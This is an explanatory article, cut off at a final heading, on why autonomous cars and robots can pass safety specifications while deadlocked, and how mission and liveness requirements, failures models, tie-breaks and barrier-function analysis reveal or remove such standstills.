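# Completeness of safety requirements: how a system can pass a safety specification and still deadlock, and how mission requirements reveal it

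## Safety requirements, mission requirements and deadlock

A safety requirement forbids a system from causing or contributing to a specified harm, such as a collision. Developers of driverless cars, robots and software agents write lists of these requirements, but a system that does nothing can often satisfy the whole list.

A driverless car is parked at the kerb with a passenger inside. Its developers have given it three rules: never collide, never exceed the speed limit and never run a red light. At eight o'clock the passenger asked to go to the station, and the car has not moved since. It has hit nothing, is not speeding and has not reached a traffic light, so it satisfies all three rules. It will keep satisfying them while it stays parked, unless another driver runs into it.

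The list lacks a mission requirement, which would require the system to achieve its task, for example by reaching a destination within a stated time. Perhaps nobody wrote one because it seemed too obvious. But tests check only written requirements, so tests based on this list don't check whether the car goes anywhere.

### Requirements, traces and tests

A requirement is one condition that a system has to meet. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) uses "specification" to mean a description of what a system should do. In practice, a specification is mostly a collection of requirements, which industry tends to write in careful prose and researchers in formal logic. Verifying a system means finding out whether it meets its requirements. Testing alone cannot settle this for an autonomous system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*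 (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that such systems work in too many different situations to test every one.

In a single test, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the tester fixes the car's starting state and the movements of everything around it. The car responds, and the run produces a trace, which is a sequence of snapshots that each record the position, speed and other relevant attributes of the car and the objects near it. The oracle is the part of the test that then assigns a pass or fail to each requirement.

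Suppose a recorder takes a snapshot of the parked car every second for ten minutes, producing a trace of 600 snapshots. For the speed rule, the oracle compares the car's speed with the limit in each snapshot, and zero is always below the limit. For the collision rule, it searches for a snapshot in which the car's outline overlaps something else, and finds none. For the red-light rule, it searches for a moment when the car crosses a stop line against a red light. The car never crosses a stop line, so the rule never applies and the car passes again. The car passes all of these checks because they search for violations and find none. A check for "at the station by half past eight" would search for the car's arrival by that time, and the car would fail if the search found nothing.

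A moving car can also pass a test that reveals little about how it drives. Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without changing anything. It passes, but the tester cannot tell whether it drove properly or recklessly. They call the general error false acceptance and trace it to tests that count too many different behaviours as correct. They also note that some test methods define safety as only the absence of collisions, a standard the parked car can easily meet.

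### Two meanings of "safety"

Engineers and logicians both use the word "safety", and they mean different things by it.

In engineering, safety concerns harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk depends on society's current values, so safety in this sense is a matter of degree. According to the guide, the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which no product is. For driverless vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

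The logicians' meaning of "safety" goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977). Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, wanted to prove that programs with several processes running at once were correct, because their steps can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. The proofs had to cover safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. The popular versions, "nothing bad happens" and "something good eventually happens", came later. Looking back, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

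This definition does not involve harm. For example, "The robot never enters the kitchen before the hall" is a safety property, even though nobody gets hurt if the robot breaks it.

Lamport's 1977 paper contains earlier examples like the parked car. Its first example of a safety property is partial correctness, which means that a program started with the correct input cannot stop without having produced the correct output. A program that runs for ever and produces nothing has this property because it never stops. Ruling it out requires a liveness property, that the program will terminate. In Lamport's worked example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most *b* of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer, *n*, always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*. This property also holds if neither process ever takes a step, because *n*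 stays at zero. Lamport's model also permits runs in which only one of the processes ever takes a step. Lamport writes that a proof of liveness has to exclude these runs, "but they do not affect safety".

The two meanings of safety often coincide. "Never collide" concerns harm and also states that something will not happen. But Sogokon and colleagues caution that safety specifications in industry do not always have the form that logicians call safety. A safety-critical requirement may be that the system eventually reaches some set of states, meets a strict deadline or does not oscillate. Their example of oscillation is an oil drill whose bit repeatedly sticks and comes loose until the pipes are damaged. Similarly, a car that has stopped on a railway crossing must get off the tracks. This is clearly a safety requirement, but it requires something to happen. It is therefore useful to distinguish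 a *safety requirement*, which concerns harm, from a *safety property*, which is defined by its logical form.

### Liveness, missions and operating conditions

*Rules of the Road* (2020), a study of safety and liveness guarantees for driverless cars on a grid of streets, defines liveness as every car reaching its final destination. The guarantee holds only in sparse traffic, because cars can completely fill a loop in the grid. Each car then waits for the space that the car in front occupies, and none can move. So whether a car makes progress can depend on how many others are on the road, however well it drives.

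A requirement that a car "eventually" reach its destination is hard to test, because a car that has spent ten minutes at the kerb might still set off in the eleventh. A mission requirement therefore usually names a deadline, and it is usually combined with safety requirements. Sogokon and colleagues describe the standard combination, called *reach-avoid*, in which the system must get from A to B without hitting an obstacle. The parked car satisfies the "avoid" requirement but not the "reach" requirement.

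Recent test suites contain requirements of this kind that a computer can check. *Language2Drive* (2026) tests driving models that take instructions in words, and pairs each instruction with a success criterion for the path the car actually drove. For "Park in space B204", the car's outline must lie inside B204 at a valid heading and a low enough speed for a required length of time. If the instruction is to hold a certain speed along a stretch of road, the car must reach that stretch and complete it, so a car that stops short fails.

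No mission requirement applies in all conditions. For example, nobody expects a robotaxi to cross a flooded road. Developers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, traffic and infrastructure conditions for which they designed the system. When a vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, the European Commission requires it to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Standing still is then the correct behaviour, so a requirements writer cannot prevent deadlock simply by forbidding the car to stop.

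### Deadlock, livelock and standstill

Two friends are on the phone and the line drops. Each waits for the other to call back, so neither calls. This is a deadlock, in which two or more parties each wait for another and none can proceed. If both friends instead redial at the same moment, get the engaged tone, hang up, and keep redialling at the same moment, they are in a livelock, in which the parties keep acting but make no progress.

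Standstill is the wider term, for any condition in which a system stops making progress on its task, whatever the cause. A pedestrian who waits for the green man at a crossing with a broken signal is at a standstill but not in a deadlock, because the signal is not waiting for the pedestrian. Driverless cars that stopped at dark traffic lights during a blackout in San Francisco were in much the same position. A system can also be at a standstill while it is moving, as when a car endlessly circles the block looking for a place to drop off its passenger.

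*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a deadlock between two driverless cars at an intersection, one going straight and the other turning left. Each stops to let the other pass, so neither moves and neither hits anything. The paper defines deadlock by drawing an arrow from each waiting car to the car it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, there is a deadlock.

A tester who looks only for loops will miss standstills like the pedestrian's at the broken signal, which would produce no loop. Looking only for stationary cars will raise false alarms, because cars also stand still in an ordinary queue at a red light.

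Cheng and colleagues class deadlock as a "non-safety-critical property", and they search for deadlocks in which no car breaks a safety constraint. The label is fair if safety means the absence of collisions, but it is harder to defend under the ISO/IEC definition, in which harm covers any injury or damage to health. Cheng and colleagues observe that deadlocked cars can block entire road segments, which could delay an ambulance and harm a patient.

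### When a pass is enough, and who decides

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In the template from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), meeting the safety requirements supports that conclusion only if the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are feasible and meet specified quality criteria. A complete set addresses every applicable safety issue, from development through to disposal. A valid set covers the behaviour needed to reduce risk to an acceptable level. A set can have one of these qualities and lack another. Leahy and colleagues also hold that engineers need precise, consistent and complete requirements before verification can begin.

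Even then, the conclusion is only that the system is acceptably *safe*. A car that never leaves its depot might well satisfy a complete set of safety requirements, but it would be useless as a taxi. To judge whether a system is acceptable overall, one has to ask whether the requirements are complete relative to a purpose, meaning that every system that satisfies them is acceptable for that purpose. A single useless system that satisfies the requirements, such as the parked car, is enough to show that they are incomplete in this sense.

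The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks whether you would rather eat poison, something non-toxic, or something edible, to show that acceptable safety takes more than not being dangerous enough to recall. The comparison also fits a parked car, which can meet its safety requirements without completing its mission, much as gravel can be non-toxic without being edible.

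Developers have to answer the question first. Under the European Commission's regulation, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD and the acceptance criteria, and must demonstrate that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Approval authorities or their technical services then assess it. Beyond avoiding harm, the system must be capable of the entire driving task and adapt to the traffic around it, for instance by not disrupting the flow. A car that could not drive at all would therefore fail, but it is less clear whether a car would fail if it drove well but occasionally pulled over and never set off again. The regulation's definition of the driving task excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination, and its performance rules for ordinary traffic include no arrival time.

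The same uncertainty applies to the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system's driving performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the standard as requiring a system to be at least as *safe* as a competent and careful human driver. The parked car fails the standard as UN News words it but may pass the Inside Global Tech version.

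Much will depend on the assessor, which is a type approval authority under the UN Regulation or a designated assessor under the parallel Global Technical Regulation. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both instruments rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on fixed pass/fail tests. The draft UN Regulation had a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under a British proposal for the regulation's official guidance, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle may wait at an unprotected turn even if others have to adjust their speed, but somebody will still have to judge when the wait has gone on too long.

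Test engineers decide what to look for before an assessor is involved, and they give deadlock low priority. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing that drew on industry practitioners, reports that the practitioners considered deadlocks between several vehicles less critical than collisions and not a current priority. They added that these deadlocks may matter more once many self-driving vehicles share the road. This ranking is reasonable for a developer with a few cars that seldom meet, but it doesn't justify neglecting deadlocks in which a single car stops and stays stopped.

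## Why a deadlocked system passes a safety specification

A system can satisfy other rules besides the parked car's three by doing nothing. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety and liveness properties precisely enough to work out which requirements a system can satisfy by stopping.

### Properties as sets of traces

A recorded trace ends when the recorder stops, but proofs are easier if every trace is infinite. Alpern and Schneider therefore treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and if a program finishes, they repeat its final state forever. A property is the set of traces it allows. A system has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to that set.

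"Never exceed the speed limit" is the set of traces in which the car's speed is at or below the limit in every state. This property and "never collide" are invariants, which require every individual state to satisfy a given condition. "The robot never enters the kitchen before the hall" is a safety property but not an invariant, because whether a robot in the kitchen has broken the rule depends on where it was earlier.

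What makes something a safety property, in the 1985 definition, is that a violation is final. If a trace breaks the property, then by some point in the trace the damage is done and no continuation can repair it. Write σ for an infinite trace, σ[*i*] for its first *i* states, and β for any infinite sequence of states that might follow. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every β, σ[*i*]β ∉ *P*.

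A collision at four minutes past ten satisfies this condition, since no amount of careful driving at five past will undo it.

For a liveness property, no finite stretch of behaviour is beyond repair. *P* is a liveness property if

for every finite α there is a β such that αβ ∈ *P*.

"The car eventually reaches the station" is a liveness property, because a car at the kerb could still set off, however long it has waited. The continuation can be any sequence of states, even one this car could not produce, so even a car with no engine has not yet violated the property.

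Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property *P* is the conjunction of a safety property *S* and a liveness property *L*. *S* can be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and *L* can be the set of all traces except those in *S* but not in *P*. The traces in both *S* and *L* are then exactly those in *P*.

It remains to show that *L* is a liveness property. Suppose it is not. Then some finite trace α has no continuation in *L*, so all its continuations lie in *S* but outside *P*. Deleting them from *S* leaves a smaller set that still contains *P*. This set is also a safety property, because a deleted trace can be recognised as soon as α is complete. That contradicts the definition of *S* as the smallest safety property containing *P*.

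For example, let *P* be "the car reaches the station and never collides". Then *S* is "the car never collides", and *L*, by this recipe, is "the car reaches the station or collides". Combining *S* and *L* gives *P*. The simpler "the car reaches the station" would also work as *L*.

If *P* is already a safety property, then *S* is *P* itself, and *L* contains every trace and so adds no constraint. The same holds for a list of 300 safety properties, because their conjunction is also a safety property.

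### Freezing a safe trace

Suppose a trace begins with the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, and an invariant holds in each of them. If everything then stops, the trace repeats *s*ₙ forever. Every state in this infinite trace is one of the original *n* + 1 states, so the invariant holds throughout. The same argument applies to any number of invariants and to a stop at any point, including at *s*₀, before the system has done anything.

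In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) defines safety by extending finite traces, repeating the last state forever. A property is a safety property if a trace satisfies it exactly when every finite beginning of the trace, extended in this way, satisfies it. So if a safety property allows a system to pass through a state, it also allows the system to stop there forever. Lamport remarks that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties.

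A deadlocked system passes most safety requirements, but not all. Alpern and Schneider count "the value of *x* differs in any two successive states" as a safety property, and a frozen system violates it immediately. (Lamport's definition excludes it.) A deadlocked system can also violate a requirement with a time limit if the clock is part of the state, because the clock keeps changing after the car has stopped.

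A system's surroundings can keep changing after it stops. If a car stops on a railway crossing, the train keeps moving, so the later states differ from the safe state in which the car stopped. The argument that a stopped system remains safe therefore holds only if its surroundings also stay still or can do no harm.

### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars, A and B, approach a crossing from different roads. Each is in one of four stages: far, waiting, crossing or gone. A far car can arrive and start waiting, a waiting car can enter, and a crossing car can leave. No car goes back a stage, and only one car moves at a time. To prevent collisions, the developers add a rule that a waiting car may enter only if the other car is neither waiting nor crossing.

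Four stages for each car make 16 joint states. The table lists the moves open in each.

| | B far | B waiting | B crossing | B gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A far** | A or B can arrive | A can arrive, B can enter | A can arrive, B can leave | A can arrive |
| **A waiting** | A can enter, B can arrive | no move | B can leave | A can enter |
| **A crossing** | A can leave, B can arrive | A can leave | collision | A can leave |
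| **A gone** | B can arrive | B can enter | B can leave | no move |

If both cars start far away, they can reach every one of the 16 states except the collision state, in which both are crossing. They could reach that state only if one car entered while the other was crossing, which the rule forbids. So "never both crossing" is an invariant of this system.

That proof holds even if no car ever gets across. When both cars are waiting, neither is allowed to enter because the other is waiting. They have no other move, so they wait forever. This deadlock happens whenever the second car arrives before the first has entered.

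The system has six possible complete runs, counting every order in which the cars can move. Four end with both cars gone and two end with both waiting. All six satisfy the invariant. A tester who always let the first car enter before sending the second would see only the four that work.

Lamport gives a program with the same flaw. Two processes share a resource, such as a printer, that only one may use at a time. Each process raises a flag when it wants the printer and then waits until the other's flag is down. If both raise their flags before either checks the other's, both wait forever. They never print at the same time, so the program meets its safety requirement.

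### Adding a tie-break

The developers can remove the deadlock by giving A priority, so that it may enter whenever B is not crossing, and leaving B's rule unchanged. If both cars are waiting, A now crosses first and B follows. They still cannot collide, because neither enters while the other is crossing. The cars can reach the same 15 states as before, but the only state without a next move is now the one in which both have left. There are again six complete runs, and all of them end in that state.

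Alpern and Schneider note that a proof of safety rests on an invariant, whereas a proof of liveness rests on well-foundedness. Proving that both cars get across therefore requires a quantity that goes down with every move and cannot go down for ever. The number of moves remaining works here, starting at six because each car has three to make. While any moves remain, at least one car can move, so both cars are gone after six moves. Under the original rule, the count could stick at four because neither car could move.

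Lamport's repair for the printer is similar. If the first process has raised its flag, the second lowers its own and tries again later. Lamport notes that essentially the same invariant proves that the processes never print together in both the faulty program and the repaired one, so someone who read only the safety proofs could not tell which program deadlocks.

When the first process has priority, it always gets its turn, but the second may not. Lamport has the reader confirm this in *Session 9 Liveness*, a tutorial on checking such programs by computer. At the crossing, a steady stream of cars on A's road could keep B waiting for ever. That is starvation, not deadlock, since the other cars keep moving.

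The six-move argument also assumes that cars take the moves open to them, and the exact wording of this assumption matters. Suppose an engineer analysing the *original* crossing assumes that "a car that can enter will eventually enter". While B is waiting and A is still far away, B can enter, so by assumption it will. But if A arrives before B enters, B can never enter, so the assumption excludes every such run. The analysis then misses the deadlock, even though the cars can still reach it.

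Lamport shows the same thing with the faulty printer program, and requires that such an assumption never rule out a finite stretch of behaviour that the program permits. A weaker assumption meets this requirement: a car that *remains* able to enter will eventually enter. Under this assumption, the deadlock in the original crossing reappears, and both cars still get across the repaired crossing.

### STOP and the failures model in CSP

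Tony Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) is a mathematical language for describing interacting systems. A trace in CSP lists events, such as "enter" and "leave", instead of states. The simplest theory of CSP, the traces model, treats a process as the set of finite traces it can perform. A process *refines*, or meets, a specification if every trace of the process is also a trace of the specification.

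CSP includes a process named STOP, which never does anything, so its only trace is the empty one. Every process has the empty trace, because nothing has happened yet when it starts. STOP therefore refines every specification in the traces model. For example, a barrier that never opens refines the specification of a barrier that lets a car enter, lets it leave, and repeats this forever.

In *A Theory of Communicating Sequential Processes* (1984), Brookes, Hoare and Roscoe set out a model that can exclude the deadlocked process, STOP. They explain that traces show only what might happen, so a theory based on traces alone cannot deal with the absence of deadlock. They therefore also record what a process can refuse to do. A *failure* is a pair (*s*, *X*), which means that after performing the trace *s*, the process can refuse every event in *X*, even if its surroundings are ready for them. A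 process refines a specification in this model only if every failure of the process is also a failure of the specification.

At the start, the specified barrier can refuse "leave", because no car is inside, but it cannot refuse "enter". STOP can refuse both. The pair (⟨⟩, {enter}), where ⟨⟩ is the empty trace, is a failure of STOP but not of the specification, so STOP no longer passes.

The model also detects a process that only sometimes gets stuck. Brookes and colleagues compare a process that performs the event *a* and then stops with one that makes a hidden internal choice between doing the same and doing nothing. Both have the same two traces, the empty one and the one consisting of *a*, but only the second process can refuse *a* at the start.

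Even in the failures model, a specification excludes STOP only if it rules out refusals. The paper also defines a process named CHAOS, which at any time can do anything or refuse everything. If CHAOS is the specification, STOP satisfies it.

### Deadlock freedom as a safety property

However, "the system never reaches a deadlocked state" is itself a safety property, since nothing a system does after reaching such a state can undo the violation. Alpern and Schneider list deadlock freedom among their examples of safety properties, and Lamport classes it the same way. At the crossing, the developers need only add "never both waiting" to their list. This is an invariant, like "never both crossing", and a system following the original rule can violate it in two moves.

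Brookes and colleagues, however, call the absence of deadlock a liveness property. One reason is that they work with events, and a list of events does not show whether another event could have followed. The term "deadlock freedom" is also ambiguous. Lamport points out that people often use it for a stronger requirement, that if some process is waiting for its turn, some process eventually gets one. This requirement is a liveness property, and it also excludes livelock.

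Some engineers include freedom from deadlock in their safety requirements. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a design that keeps a driverless car under control when parts of its computer system fail. Depending on the fault, the car drives to a repair shop, pulls over or brakes hard. The first of the design's five safety requirements is that the automated driving system is deadlock-free. The formal version requires that at least one further action be possible after any sequence of actions.

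The team modelled the design and checked it against the requirements with a model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model. When the car's internal network could hold one or two messages at a time, the model met all five requirements. When it could hold three, an early version of the model had 215 million states, and after more than ten days the checker found a deadlock. One controller had filled the network with reports about a faulty sensor. A second controller had detected that the first was faulty and was trying to send the command to drive to a repair shop, but the network was full. The team fixed this by letting the second controller receive reports while its command waited.

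This deadlock is also a safety matter in the engineers' sense, because the car could be moving when its controllers get stuck. But it only concerns messages inside one car. The car could meet all five requirements without ever reaching a destination. For example, it could stand at a junction all day while its controllers exchanged messages without getting stuck.

So the objection is correct, and developers can write a safety specification that a deadlocked system fails. The original crossing passed because its developers wrote "never both crossing" but not "never both waiting".

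Adding deadlock freedom as a second requirement still leaves the specification incomplete, because it requires that a move be available but not that anyone take it. If both cars stay away for ever, either could still arrive at any moment, so they are not deadlocked and they satisfy both requirements.

### Cars that can always choose to stay

Even the check for available moves can go wrong, depending on how the engineer models standing still. The table has two reachable states with no move, one in which both cars are waiting and one in which both are gone. A checker that reports every state without a move will report both, although the run is supposed to end in the second. To avoid this false alarm, the engineer might give the cars an extra move, "stay", which leaves them where they are. A model of a driverless car may have this move anyway, because a driver can choose to wait.

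If "stay" is always available, the system can take a step from every state, even the one in which both cars are waiting, because it can return to the same state. The checker therefore no longer reports a deadlock, although the cars are still stuck. The formal requirement that Fu and colleagues used would not detect the problem either, because a system that can repeat one action forever always has a next action available.

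Lamport's definitions avoid this problem by counting only steps that change something. In his tutorial, a process that tests whether a shared resource is free, finds that it isn't and tests again has not taken a step. By the same standard, "stay" is not an exit, so the checker again reports the two waiting cars as a deadlock. The engineer can then mark "both gone" as an acceptable ending instead of adding moves to keep the checker from reporting it.

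The engineer also has to decide which changes count. If the model includes hazard lights, two stuck cars can keep changing the state forever by flashing them, so the checker should count only moves that take a car from one stage to another. This rule still fails if cars can back away. A and B could repeatedly reverse, come forward, and meet exactly as before. Every move changes a car's stage and every state has an exit, but neither car gets across. This is a livelock, and a search for states without exits won't find it. The checker has to search for a cycle of states in which a car keeps waiting and no car ever enters, or the developers have to set a time limit so that a finite recording can show that the cars missed it.

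## Finding the safety rules that can bring a system to a standstill

The two cars at the crossing got stuck because of the rule their developers had added to prevent collisions. Safety rules often cause standstills, so an analyst can examine the rules for possible standstills before anyone runs a test. For example, road users can each wait for another to go first, a safety filter can cancel a robot's motion, and a cautious planner can reject every path.

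### Circular waiting

In 1971, the computer scientist Edward Coffman and two colleagues listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur. They had in mind programs that compete for resources such as memory, but the conditions apply to traffic too:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one party can use a resource at a time.
- **Hold and wait:** a party keeps what it has while it waits for more.
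- **No pre-emption:** nobody can take a resource away from the party that holds it.
- **Circular wait:** the parties form a closed loop, in which each waits for something that the next one holds.

Suppose four cars reach a crossroads without signals at the same moment, one from each direction, and all want to go straight on. The rule is to give way to traffic from the right. The car heading south from the north waits for the car from the west, which is on its right. The car from the west waits for the car from the south, which waits for the car from the east, which waits for the car from the north, so none can move without breaking the rule.

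| Condition | At the crossroads | A remedy that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Two cars cannot occupy the same patch of road | A bridge that carries one road over the other |
| Hold and wait | Each car keeps its priority over the car on its left while it waits for the car on its right | A driver who waves another car through |
| No pre-emption | No car can make another give up its priority | A police officer who sends one car first |
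| Circular wait | North waits for west, west for south, south for east and east for north | A main road whose traffic always has priority |

A designer needs to break only one of the conditions. The tie-break that fixed the two-car crossing broke the circular wait, because car A no longer had to wait for car B when car B was also waiting.

*A low-cost Framework for Decentralized Autonomous Intersection Management* (Katole and Sinha, 2023) proposes a protocol for driverless cars that breaks two of the conditions. Each car slows to 20 km/h and then waits outside the junction in a six-metre zone with room for only one car. It then reads the other cars' indicators and looks up which of the intended manoeuvres can safely happen together. The largest group of compatible cars goes first. If two groups are the same size, the group with the car from the highest-priority lane goes first. Lane priority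 is fixed, starting in the north and running clockwise.

The four cars from the example form two groups, north with south and east with west. The tie-break favours the north lane, so north and south cross first, then east and west.

Cars wait outside the junction until they can cross all of it, so none holds one part while waiting for another. This prevents hold-and-wait inside the junction, and the fixed order of lanes prevents circular wait among the cars outside it. Each of the four lanes can be empty or hold a car going left, right or straight on, which gives 4⁴ − 1 = 255 cases with at least one car. Katole and Sinha checked them all and found no deadlock.

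The argument depends on every car agreeing on which car has priority. If one car misreads another's indicator, each may conclude that the other has priority, and both will wait. The protocol also assumes no human drivers. A car that wants to turn across the traffic could still starve, because new arrivals could keep forming larger groups without it.

### Safety filters that cancel motion

A robot can get stuck even when no other agent is waiting. Many robots have a nominal controller, which computes a velocity that would take the robot to its goal, and a safety filter, which changes that velocity if it would break a safety constraint. Engineers often build the filter from a *control barrier function*, a function *h* of the robot's position that is positive where the robot is safe, zero on the edge of the unsafe region and negative inside it. The filter limits how fast *h* can fall, and tightens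 the limit as *h* approaches zero, so that *h* never becomes negative. It picks the velocity closest to the nominal controller's velocity that stays within this limit.

Suppose the robot's goal is at (0, 0), with distances in metres, and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). A suitable barrier function is

*h*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* − 3)² + *y*² − 1.

If the robot moves with velocity (*vₓ*, *v_y*), then *h* changes at the rate 2(*x* − 3)*vₓ* + 2*y* *v_y*. The filter requires

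2(*x* − 3)*vₓ* + 2*y* *v_y* ≥ −α*h*(*x*, *y*),

where α is a positive number that sets how fast the robot may approach the obstacle. Take α = 1. The desired velocity is minus the position, so the robot heads straight for the goal and slows down as it gets closer. It starts at (6, 0), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal.

| Robot's position | *h* | Desired speed towards the goal (m/s) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) |
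|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| (5, 0) | 3 | 5 | 0.75 |
| (4.1, 0) | 0.21 | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

At (4, 0), the robot touches the edge of the obstacle and the condition becomes *vₓ* ≥ 0. The desired velocity is (−4, 0), and the nearest permitted velocity is (0, 0). The robot could move sideways, but a velocity of (0, 1) is further from (−4, 0) than (0, 0) is, so the filter sets the velocity to zero. Strictly, the robot never reaches (4, 0). It gets to within a millimetre in a little over eight seconds and keeps slowing down.

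Control engineers usually call this a deadlock, but by the definition used so far it is a standstill, because the obstacle isn't waiting for the robot.

A slight sideways push frees this robot. Suppose the push moves it round the edge of the obstacle by an angle θ, measured at the obstacle's centre. The filter removes the part of the desired velocity that points into the obstacle and leaves the part that runs along the edge. That part is 3 sin θ metres per second, directed away from (4, 0), so the robot at first speeds up as it slides away. After a push of one degree, it takes about 1.7 seconds to get about 109 degrees round, where it has a clear line to the goal. This kind of stuck point is called a *saddle*, meaning that the robot approaches it along one line but a small push to either side sends it away.

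*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find such points. With this kind of filter, a robot can come to rest away from its goal only on the edge of the unsafe region. For a robot that sets its velocity directly, this happens where the desired velocity points straight into the obstacle. An analyst can find these locations by solving an equation. They do not depend on α or on which valid barrier function the designer picks, so changing either won't remove them. Mestres and colleagues also prove that, borderline cases aside, a single bounded obstacle in the plane produces an odd number of stuck points, with one more saddle than stable points, so there is always at least one.

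### When a push is not enough

A stuck point is stable if the robot returns to it after a small push. Changing the nominal controller is enough to create one. Suppose the desired velocity is (−*x*, −6*y*), so that the robot corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as before. Without the obstacle, it would still reach the goal. With the obstacle, a robot that has moved a small angle θ away from (4, 0) slides back at about 2θ metres per second. The obstacle has two other stuck points, at (3.6, 0.8) and (3.6, −0.8). Both are saddles, which fits the count of one more saddle than stable points. The robot has to move more than 53 degrees round the obstacle from (4, 0) to get free.

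In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) found the same effect with the same six-to-one ratio. Their controller combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, a measure of the system's distance from its goal that the controller tries to reduce. A robot that started well away from a round obstacle still got stuck against it. To prevent this, they rotate the uneven pull as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull never points straight into it. They proved that this removes the points on the edge of a convex obstacle where the robot can get stuck, and in their simulations the robot then reached its goal.

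The obstacle's shape matters too. Suppose the obstacle has a flat front along the line *x* = 4 and the robot uses the original desired velocity. The filter cancels the forward motion and leaves a sideways velocity of −*y*, which takes the robot back to the point directly opposite its goal. A push along the wall therefore frees the robot only if it carries the robot past the end. Mestres and colleagues describe a non-convex obstacle that has stable stuck points with every nominal controller that would otherwise reach the goal.

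### Robots that block one another

When the obstacle is another robot with its own filter, the result can be a true deadlock. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied two robots that meet head-on, each with its goal beyond the other. They proved that the robots always stop at their minimum separation. Making one robot more aggressive changes when each starts to brake but gives neither any sideways velocity. Three identical robots that start at the corners of a triangle and head for the opposite sides also deadlock. When the team tried this with three real robots, someone had to free them by hand.

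Small pushes can release such robots, but Grover and colleagues warn that they may jam again. How much a push helps seems to depend on what each robot can compute. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) cites an analysis in which the deadlock between two robots is an unstable saddle, like the point (4, 0). According to *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026), such results cover only small groups and need central information or jointly computed controls, and deadlocks remain stable when each robot follows a purely local policy.

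Earlier simulations partly support this. In *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, Jankovic and Santillo (2020) found that vehicles which computed only their own controls were generally worse at reaching their destinations promptly than vehicles under a centralised controller, which computed the controls for all of them. The exception was a policy in which each vehicle estimated what all the others would do and corrected its estimates by watching them. This policy did as well as the centralised controller, so local control can work if each vehicle takes the others' reactions into account.

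One remedy is to wait for a deadlock and then break it. In a long multi-vehicle experiment in *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), deadlock occurred with every barrier-function method tested. The researchers added a check for pairs of vehicles that kept similar headings for too long, which triggered a turning manoeuvre of 100 time steps.

Other remedies try to break the circular wait by settling which robot goes first before any has to stop. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) describes a controller that checks for symmetric approaches at every step and adjusts a robot's speed if it finds one. Sinhmar and colleagues let the order emerge from the robots' movements. Each robot has an internal variable that speeds it up when positive and slows it down when negative. If one robot speeds up slightly, the others observe it and slow down, which strengthens the first robot's tendency to go. As a conflict becomes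 urgent, this feedback grows strong enough to make shared hesitation unstable, so a tiny difference in timing decides the order.

In 250 simulated runs with between 4 and 32 robots, every robot using this method reached its goal without breaking the minimum distance. LivePoint, the best of the older methods compared, fell well short of that and did worse as the groups grew. The comparison comes from the new method's developers. In two trials with six real robots, each robot's starting position differed by no more than 2.5 centimetres between trials, yet the same robot crossed first in one and last in the other.

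The guarantee holds only if every robot cooperates and uses the same controller. It also excludes head-on meetings, where Grover and colleagues proved that deadlock is inevitable. Sinhmar and colleagues leave those to a separate planner that can change the robots' paths.

Rostomyan and colleagues instead use a central controller for robots whose straight corridors cross. The designer states which robot of each pair should tend to yield, and the controller starts to slow that robot before the safety constraint takes effect. The paper gives conditions that rule out deadlock for any number of robots. But it defines deadlock as every robot having stopped with none having cleared the conflict zone, so an analyst should check separately that the remaining robots can still move after the first has crossed.

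### The freezing robot

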